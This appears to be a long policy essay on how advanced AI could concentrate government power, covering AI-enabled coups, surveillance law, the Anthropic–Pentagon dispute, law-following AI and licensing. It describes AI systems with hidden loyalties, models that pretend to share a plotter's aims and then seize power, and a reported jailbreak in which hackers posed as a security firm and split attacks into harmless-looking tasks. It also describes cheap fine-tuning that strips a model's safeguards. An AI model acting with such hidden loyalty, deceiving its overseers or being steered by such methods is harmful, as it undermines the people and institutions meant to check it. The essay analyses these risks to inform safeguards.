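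1. An army or government could replace its staff with AI that puts one leader's orders above everything else. The leader need not be planning a coup when this happens. A president who commands the armed forces has a lawful reason to want military robots to obey him, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone has settled what they should do if his orders break the law.
2. An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person, as a spy does. Davidson and his co-authors suspect senior executives of AI companies most, because such companies will increasingly use AI to build new AI, and a hidden loyalty could pass from each generation to the next with few people watching. In April 2025, researchers had already trained models to deceive their users, but the deception was basic and easy to detect.
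3. A few people could have far better AI than everyone else. Developers may keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for good safety reasons, while executives or officials insist on access for themselves. They could then use the systems to plan political strategy, break into military machines or build weapons in secret.

Each route makes the others easier. For example, a president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need only a tenth of the armed forces to be loyal if the other nine-tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

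Forethought counts heads of state, including elected ones, among the most likely perpetrators of a takeover. They already have lawful authority over the army and the civil service, can demand access to secret systems on national security grounds, and may have emergency powers. They can also proceed gradually. Democratic backsliding that removes the last checks on a leader is known as an executive coup, and it may never be clear which day the old order ended. In the interview, Davidson cited Venezuela as a case where backsliding went this far. He thinks mature democracies have resisted military coups much better than executive coups.

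Such leaders have so far needed many helpers, and have had to give them reasons that decent people could accept. With AI staff, they could avoid much of this effort. As with surveillance, cheap AI labour would also let a government fully use legal powers it has never had enough staff to exercise, for example by enforcing minor rules only against its opponents.

The argument describes a possible coup without estimating how likely it is. Armies have good reasons to avoid machines that obey one person, and Forethought expects pressure to make military AI follow the law. The plotter's machines might also only be pretending to share his aims, in which case they might take power themselves soon after his coup succeeded.

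### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Workers and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate too. A general strike helped to defeat Kapp, and most governments can't function for long without taxes on people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could remove this source of influence without a coup. If a state got most of its money from taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. AI could also give the state more influence over what citizens think, which might make it harder for them to organise against it.

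Forethought, as many economists would, compares automating the state's work to the resource curse, the idea that governments living on oil revenue often answer less to their citizens than governments that have to tax them. The evidence is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. But even the richest oil state still needs people to teach, police and fight, so a state that had automated this work would be in a position no government has been in before.

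*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that people would lose their economic power, because humans would still own capital after wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI systems will end up with all the money. But human ownership of capital would do less to protect democracy, since the owners would be a small fraction of the population. A ruler who needed only the owners' support would have what selectorate theory calls a small winning coalition.

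*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI could do only part of the work, governments would still need workers, who could still strike.

### Would superintelligence end democracy by default?

Michael Dickens makes a stronger claim in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people. He argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual bad actor can do too much damage, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat all opposition.

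His example is an American military research agency that builds such a system. If the head of the programme decided to seize power and the president sent the army to stop him, the system would defeat the army. Congress could do even less. Democracy would survive only if the person in control allowed it to, whichever country had built the system.

Dickens allows two exceptions. AI might improve slowly and spread widely, so that no new generation of systems could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might refuse orders that violated people's liberties. That would mean building a system whose refusals nobody could override, and people might be unable to correct a mistake in its design.

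A commenter on the essay expects a messy, contested outcome instead, because dozens of serious developers in rival countries are competing and perhaps none will ever gain control before the others respond. This is a good objection as long as the leading developers stay close together, but it would be much weaker if self-improving AI gave one developer a long lead.

The reply also points out that overwhelming military superiority did not let the United States govern Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. American forces could win battles there, but they needed local people to staff the ministries and police the towns. Dickens could answer that a superintelligence would do this work itself. The comparison therefore applies mainly to a ruler whose AI can fight but can't run a country.

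Nuclear weapons also gave a few governments an extreme advantage without making the world totalitarian. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world, which shows that people with a decisive advantage don't always use it. But bombs can't collect taxes or guard prisons, so governments that had them still depended on their own people.

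Insiders may also leak, sabotage or resign, and a plot to take over the country would give them strong reasons to. A data centre also depends on the surrounding country for electricity and staff. Both points matter most in the early years, while people still do most of the work. Whether Dickens is right about what will normally happen therefore depends largely on whether one group could automate nearly everything it needs before anyone else can stop it. He has shown that this would be disastrous, but not that it is the normal outcome.

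### What exists now

Most of these scenarios need machines that nobody has built. In April 2025, Forethought said that all three routes it described required AI much more advanced than what existed then. AI has improved quickly since, but no army has robots that can do everything its soldiers do. In mid-2026, Lawfare judged that the best AI systems had not yet transformed how the US executive branch works, but expected they would.

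Governments can already do the monitoring that Nagawa describes. They can link records about their own officials and look for patterns, and they can let software handle routine cases that several clerks used to see. Barak's automated tax office would take more work, since an agency would have to trust AI with decisions that people now make and sign. It would also make the government depend on the engineers who train and maintain the software. These engineers would be far fewer than today's tax inspectors, but for some time they could refuse orders.

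### A check that did not depend on the ruler

Refusal matters so much to the argument about concentrated power because it did not depend on a ruler's goodwill. A ruler could dismiss a watchdog or ignore a court, but even without a constitution he needed people to carry out his orders. People often obeyed anyway, as Dutch registrars mostly did under the Germans in 1941. Still, every ruler had to consider which orders his staff might refuse.

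Replacing officials with AI saves any government wages, but removing people who could refuse an order helps bad governments more than good ones. If each official has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing a lawful order, an order that needs 50 officials goes through 99.5 per cent of the time, so cutting the number to five gains a lawful government less than half a percentage point. If each official has a 1 in 20 chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others, the same cut raises the order's chance of success from 7.7 to 77 per cent. If refusals are partly linked, the chance rises from 54 to 86 per cent.

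A government that automates its offices purely to save money therefore leaves its successor a staff that is less likely to refuse orders. If the successor is bad, it will also be harder to remove, and the model of changing governments gave its most pessimistic results under that assumption.

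## Which checks could bind a government that uses advanced AI?

If software replaces officials who might have refused an order, some other check has to replace their refusals. The main candidates are laws against particular uses of AI, terms in AI companies' contracts, systems trained to refuse unlawful orders, and arrangements that keep one office from having all the best AI. Almost any of these will restrain a government that intends to behave well, but it is harder to restrain one that wants to evade them.

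### The European limits on live facial recognition

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has barred police from using "real-time" biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

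A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours, and if the answer is no they have to stop and delete the data. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed their own law allowing them.

A government could get around the Act's limits on live identification in at least two ways. It could search recorded footage, which the Act restricts less, or use systems only for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act does not cover.

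Hungary tested the Act's limits within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who marched anyway, with fines of up to about €500. Attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, and Hungarian and European rights groups argued that the law was illegal. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for matching, so the government could argue that the system did not work in real time. No European court had ruled before the Budapest march on 28 June. More than 100,000 people came, and the police announced in July that they would not penalise them. As in Leipzig, the size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than any rule did.

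European law has one advantage as a check because a national government does not control all of its enforcement. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. The daily fines were still accumulating a year later, so even a penalty the government could not avoid did not quickly change its policy.

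### Data that American agencies can buy

The United States has no federal equivalent of these limits, and its constitutional protections have a large gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But many phone apps also collect location data, which brokers buy and resell. Agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant to buy data that anyone else can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* applied to purchases, and that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search Americans' location data.

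An agency could use AI to link records and trace the daily movements of everyone who attends a particular mosque or union meeting. That would be mass surveillance in a way that five searches are not, yet every step might be legal.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for such purchases. The Senate never voted on it. Supporters have also tried to attach a ban to the renewal of Section 702, which was still stalled in mid-November 2026.

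Even if Congress closed the gap, enforcing a ban would depend on agencies admitting what they buy. A ban would still help, because auditors could find purchases in brokers' invoices and the law could punish the sellers as well.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the gap in the law remains, a promise to use AI only lawfully does not rule out mass surveillance. This was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute.

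American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

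It had a different reason for keeping each one. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to comply using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

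The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

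Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the directives and one of the designations on 26 March. Lin (2026) wrote that the order did not require the Department of War to use Claude or stop it from moving to another provider. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

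### Why two courts disagreed

Lin made her injunction permanent after ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military was using it, which the government later backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

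Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor, rejecting its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Department could also still decline to buy Claude, as the National Law Review (2026) pointed out.

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

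Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the statutes. The statute before Lin defines a supply chain risk as something "an adversary" might do, such as sabotage. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter.

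The courts also read the facts differently. Lin thought the two restrictions existed only on paper, because Anthropic can't see how the Department uses Claude or change a model after delivering it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains the models and could build the restrictions into them, so a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Both views can be right, since a company that can't change a delivered model still trains the next one. But the two views suggest different remedies. The Department already tests each new model before using it, and never showed Lin why those tests would miss a hidden refusal.

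The conflict over free speech is harder to reconcile. Katsas concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, while Lin concluded that it had done so because the company complained in public. Hegseth's announcement, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", fits Lin's reading better. Michael's friendly email does too, though it might only mean that the Department badly wanted the model.

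Henderson objected that contractors must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress meant the law for foreign saboteurs, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. For now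 the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ban on all other business with Anthropic is gone.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more calmly that decisions about war should belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Someone who likes Anthropic's two restrictions might still object if another company denied weapons to a democracy under attack or helped only the party it preferred.

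The usual answer is that an elected government is entitled to use its legal powers, which do not normally include a right to any product on any terms it chooses. A company's refusal to sell leaves those powers unchanged. Congress had also never voted to let the military use AI to watch Americans, so Hegseth's demand reflected the wishes of the executive rather than a decision by the voters' representatives. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier, which suggests he was not seeking control over its operations.

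Whether "veto" is a fair word depends on when a company can say no. Turning down a contract leaves the army free to make other plans, but stopping an operation that has already begun would be far more dangerous. The Department's case is supported here by Michael's statement in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed, in a December 2025 meeting, that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A general would understandably object strongly to that. Lin treated it as an offer to be flexible, and found no other evidence that Anthropic had asked for a role in operations.

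On balance, Anthropic was entitled to refuse and the Department was entitled to buy elsewhere. Barring other companies from dealing with Anthropic went well beyond that. But the argument for a company's freedom to refuse weakens as its product gets harder to replace. If only one firm could supply what an army needs, its terms would amount to public policy, and a legislature ought to set them.

### What the refusal achieved

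Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

An order that needs 50 people fails if one of them refuses and can't be replaced, but a government choosing among five AI suppliers needs only one to agree. Even if each supplier has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five refuse only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). A government that can run a freely available model on its own computers doesn't need any supplier to agree.

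Refusal does delay the government. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the earlier model of changing governments, with a 4 per cent yearly chance of recovery and a 3 per cent annual discount rate, delaying a tool by half a year prevents only about 3 per cent of the harm it would do in a spell of bad government.

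Anthropic's refusal may have mattered more as disclosure, because few people outside the government would otherwise have known that the government was asking AI companies to drop every restriction the law did not require. But the punishment was also public, and seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that no company can keep a safety promise if a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026) reported in July that a version of next year's defence bill would have prohibited designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

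### AI that obeys the law before its user

A contract binds the government only through a court, whereas a model trained to refuse could stop a misuse while it is happening. In *Law-Following AI*, the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, and they think the case is strongest for agents that do government work. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever employs them and will break the law when that benefits their employer. Under their proposal, the law would give AI agents duties without necessarily giving them rights.

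Boaz Barak's imaginary tax agency, staffed by AI, shows how law-following AI agents might check a government. Since 1998, American law has made it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer, and it requires any employee who receives such a request to report it. A law-following agent would refuse to open the audit. If the law gave it the same duties as an employee, it would also report the request to the inspector general.

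An AI agent that follows the law would protect people only from what the law forbids. It could track Americans through purchased location data for as long as that stayed legal. In Germany in March 1933, it would have had to decide whether the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet legislate, was valid even though the Communist deputies were missing from the vote. Most German judges accepted the act.

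Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks Claude to do more than obey the law. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed, and to refuse to help them even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It also warns that laws may fail to anticipate powerful AI, or may change in ways that make dangerous concentrations of power more likely.

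To judge whether power is legitimate, the constitution asks about three things:

- **Process.** Did someone gain the power by means that people widely recognise as fair, such as winning an election, or by fraud, coercion or getting round constitutional limits?
- **Accountability.** Do courts, elections, a free press or other institutions still check the power, and can anyone undo it later?
- **Transparency.** Is the person acting openly, or does the plan depend on secrecy?

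Claude should also consider how much power is at stake and how reversible the harm would be. It must never help anyone seize extreme and plainly illegitimate control, but it uses its judgement in lesser cases.

A president who wins an election and then cancels the next one gained power through a fair process but has escaped accountability. An elected government that tracks protesters with purchased data is harder to judge. It breaks no statute, but no judge approves the tracking and the protesters don't know about it. Careful lawyers might disagree about that case, so it would be surprising if an AI model always judged it correctly.

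### What the model is told, and who trains it

An AI system has to judge an order from the information it has, and the person giving the order usually controls that information. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A government agency could use the same methods and support its false story with genuine official documents.

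Some of this comes down to how many cases one system sees. Suppose that one taxpayer in 1,000 is a prominent critic of the government, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the tax agency's leaders are sending an AI agent only critics' files. An agent that receives a single critic's file should put the chance of a plot at

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 per cent.

That is too low to refuse a routine audit. But if its next file also belongs to a critic, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. An agent that remembers earlier cases is therefore much better at noticing a political purge, and a government planning one would give each copy a single file. (Letting every copy see all the files would solve this, but it would also create the kind of linked database that makes persecution easier.)

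Anyone who can train a model can also train it to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Companies have since become more careful about who can retrain their best models, so to do this a government would probably need a copy of the model or the company's help. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how it might try to get that help.

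The constitution tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it, because its values might be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. It also asks Claude to refuse to take part in a power grab, but not to actively work to defeat one. This restraint seems wise while nobody can verify what a model really values, but it means that Claude's refusals last only as long as the people in charge of its training want them to.

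Governments may not be using these general models. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models don't fully fit. National security agencies use Claude Gov, a separate version, so outsiders can't assume that it would refuse the same things. Under the Washington court's ruling, the Pentagon can lawfully exclude a model because its developer trained it to refuse. If that ruling stands, a model that declines certain orders more reliably will be easier to call a supply chain risk.

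No legislature is publicly known to have required governments to use law-following AI. Such a law would help by preventing agencies from treating a model's refusal of an unlawful order as a defect. For the law to work, outsiders would need to test the models that agencies actually run, including whether they refuse unlawful orders from a president.

### Dividing access

A government could also be easier to check if other institutions had their own AI. This takes several forms, parts of which already exist.

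When a government buys AI from several companies, one developer's hidden flaw or hidden loyalty doesn't affect the whole state. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the events of February showed that having several suppliers also makes it easier to drop one that objects, so this check protects the state from its suppliers more than it protects the public from abuse by the state.

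Tamper-evident records would make it harder to hide how officials use AI. A computer can reduce any file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes the hash of the entry before it, so someone who changes an old instruction has to recompute every later hash. If a court received the latest hash every evening, the recomputed hashes would not match the ones it held.

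Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch forged website certificates, and Estonia uses linked hashes to protect records of who has opened patients' files. No government is publicly known to log its instructions to AI this way, with an outside body holding the hashes. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

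A log of this kind shows whether anyone has altered the entries, but not whether officials entered everything. They could run a second copy of the model without logging. The surveillance court pointed to this kind of gap when it complained about Section 702 filters that leave no record.

The last form of divided access gives legislatures, courts and auditors AI as good as the executive's. An auditor with it could read millions of payments or search warrants instead of a small sample, and might notice that an agency was investigating only one party's donors. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches. The next month, the US House of Representatives announced that up to 6,000 of its staff would get Microsoft's AI assistant.

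This is still far from equal access. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026, it briefed senior officials at several agencies and gave government partners access. No one was required to do the same for Congress or the courts. The GSA is also part of the executive, and it suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the day of Trump's order. A legislature that gets its AI through the executive it is supposed to check could lose access just as quickly.

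An auditor with AI as capable as the government's still can't analyse files she isn't allowed to see. Congress already employs capable investigators, and agencies have usually delayed them by withholding documents.

### What works without the executive's cooperation

Most of these checks combine something the executive has to do with something other people can do without it:

| Check | What needs the executive's cooperation | What other people can do anyway |
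|---|---|---|
| Laws on surveillance | Police and agencies ask for approval and admit what they use or buy | Courts outside the country can impose fines, and people can sue the companies that supply the tools |
| Suppliers' terms | The government keeps to the contract and doesn't punish the company | A company can refuse to sell and say why |
| AI trained to refuse | Agencies use the model and leave its training alone | Developers can train and publish models that refuse, and outsiders can test those |
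| Tamper-evident records | Officials use only the systems that keep a log | Courts or legislatures can keep hashes that officials can't change |
| AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Agencies hand over their files | These bodies can buy AI from their own budgets and use it on public records |

Suing a supplier has limited government access to an AI tool at least once. An Illinois law lets people sue companies that take their biometric data without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups used it against Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs on the internet. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed not to sell access to most private businesses nationwide, or to Illinois police for five years. The limit on police sales did not require any police department's consent. But federal agencies could still buy access, and such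 a suit would not affect a government that had its own facial recognition software.

The actions in the right-hand column mostly slow a government down or expose it. This is valuable while the government can still lose an election or a court case. In the United States in 2026, for example, Anthropic won in one court and lost in another, and the government kept arguing in both. If a ruler ignores courts, refusals by a supplier or a model protect people only until he finds another supplier or retrains or replaces the model. Both kinds of refusal work better if he needs outside companies for chips, engineers and new models, and much less well if the state has its own.

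## Should governments build, license or halt advanced AI?

A state with its own engineers, chips and models would not depend on suppliers that could refuse it. Some people who worry about advanced AI still want governments to build it, while others want governments to license or stop the companies that build it. Any of these powers could pass to a worse government, as the Dutch registers did. Whether a power is worth creating depends on what a worse government could do with it, how easily that government could have created it anyway, and what people would lose if no government had it.

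### A government project

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note by the research group Forethought, makes a conditional case for a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Whoever runs the first such project decides whom its AI obeys. If the AI then improved itself fast enough, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army of machines and disarm every other country without bloodshed, which would in effect make its governing board a world government.

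Forethought claims only that nobody can rule this out. If it happened, the makeup of the board would matter enormously. Company boards exist to look after shareholders. A chief executive whose AI took orders from him could outwit his board or ignore it, and even a board that kept control would represent very few people. Democracies at least have practice in restraining political power. Forethought also expects a government to take over any private project that came close to success, and then to have to design the project's governance in a hurry.

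Under Forethought's safeguards, several democracies would run the project together, so that the others could oppose any member that became authoritarian. Each would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country might otherwise gain power by mass-producing digital citizens. The shares would roughly reflect size, since with one vote per country, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. The arrangement would expire after some years, when its members could design something better with AGI's help. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because they might otherwise try to steal the model or attack the project.

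People in those outside countries would have the least protection. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including everyone multiplies it by only about another ten. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. But most of the world would then live under a government it could not vote out, and elected governments have often treated such people far worse than their own voters. How outsiders fare would therefore depend heavily on the promises made to them, and Forethought doesn't explain how to make those promises credible.

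Its example of a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the consortium behind the first commercial communications satellites. The interim agreement of 1964 gave the American member about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement that replaced it in 1973 capped every member at 40 per cent, so a dominant country did give up its majority. But nobody could have used communications satellites to conquer the other members. A president with troops around an AGI project's data centres could ignore both the votes and the agreement's expiry date, and Forethought's own study of AI-enabled coups lists heads of state among the people most likely to attempt one.

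An earlier Forethought analysis, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively opposed merging the Western developers into one. Supporters of a merger expect less racing between companies and better protection against theft. Forethought thought a merger could either reduce or increase both racing and theft. A single American project might alarm China into speeding up and would be a more attractive target for spies, and the government could help several companies with security without merging them. Forethought saw a clearer danger in concentrating power, because developers who compete for customers give many people access to nearly the best AI and can watch one another.

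A bad government that had not inherited a public AI project could nationalise a private developer. It could easily seize the chips, but engineers could resign, and the takeover would be public and open to challenge in court. Inheriting a project whose staff already worked for the state would avoid these obstacles. If AI were improving as fast as Forethought's scenario assumes, even a few months' delay could matter.

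If no government builds AGI, one company might build it alone. Dwarkesh Patel, who opposes a government takeover of AI, agrees that it would be unacceptable for a private company to be the only one able to build robot armies, but he expects many competitors. A public project therefore makes sense as a fallback if one developer pulls far ahead, but much less sense while several are close together.

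### Licences and vague words

Licensing would leave development to companies but let officials decide which models the companies may release. Anthropic has suggested that the regulation of nuclear energy or finance may be the right comparison for the most advanced systems. Patel thinks this would hand a future leader "a fully loaded bazooka", because officials can make terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" mean whatever they like. They could call a model manipulative for telling users that the government's tariffs are misguided, a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an "autonomy risk" for refusing orders on principle.

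Something like this has happened in broadcasting. American television stations had to renew their licences regularly by showing that they served the "public interest, convenience and necessity". In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told his aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested the licences of its two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both after more than two years of expensive litigation. The vague standard made the threat possible, and a commission with some independence from the president decided the outcome. Such commissions have become weaker since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals.

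The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok reaches a similar conclusion from public choice theory, which assumes that officials pursue their own interests like everyone else. In *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* (2024), he argues that politicians have little reason to care about harm to the whole world or to later generations, but do have reasons to please small, well-organised groups and to develop AI for their own purposes. Regulation would then block useful products while governments kept developing dangerous ones.

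The EU's AI Act fits this prediction fairly well, since it doesn't cover systems used only for the military or national security. But Tabarrok also thought no government was ready to regulate the risk of AI acting against human interests, and California did so the following year. His argument also applies to companies, whose managers have no more reason than politicians to pay for safety that mostly benefits strangers. Patel concedes that a company with safeguards loses its lead unless competitors adopt them too, which is the usual reason for making them compulsory.

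Refusing to pass a licensing law may not stop a bad government from coercing AI companies either. No such law existed when the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, so officials used two supply chain laws meant largely for foreign suppliers such as Huawei. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* concludes that the "supply chain risk" law should be repealed, despite its usefulness against Huawei, because the government has proved it can't use the law responsibly. Narrowing the two laws might be enough, since Anthropic lost only under the more broadly worded one. If Congress limited both to suppliers under foreign control, they would keep most of their value.

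Some critics called Anthropic's supporters hypocrites for objecting to government pressure after years of asking for government control. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who had asked for more oversight himself, answers that it matters how the government uses that control. Someone can want a fire chief to be able to close streets and still object if he closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

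That is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. But Patel could reply that some future fire chief will take bribes, so whoever gives fire chiefs the power should also work out how to prevent that. Wiblin sees the same problem in the military. He thinks a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits on AI because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor.

### Rules that leave little to decide

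California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) shows that a legislature can define "catastrophic risk" fairly narrowly. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, so a model that criticises government policy, such as tariffs, would not qualify.

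Large developers have to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it and report serious incidents. If they don't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but no official can keep a model off the market for being too dangerous. An attorney general with a grudge could sue one company and ignore its rivals, though the company could cite a definite rule in court.

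Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Companies may not follow the plans they publish, and audits can check whether they do. But an auditor picked by the company may go easy on it to get repeat business, while one picked by a hostile official could be used to punish it.

Choosing auditors at random avoids both problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits would be harder, because no agreed instrument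 measures whether a model is safe. An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly.

Patel would rather regulate destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would also be illegal if a person carried them out. He also wants laws on how the government itself may use AI. Banning uses gives officials little discretion over developers, but officials mostly enforce such bans after the harm is done. That works for fraud but would be little help against an engineered epidemic, so some duties have to apply before release.

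### A pledge and a task force

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement over a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

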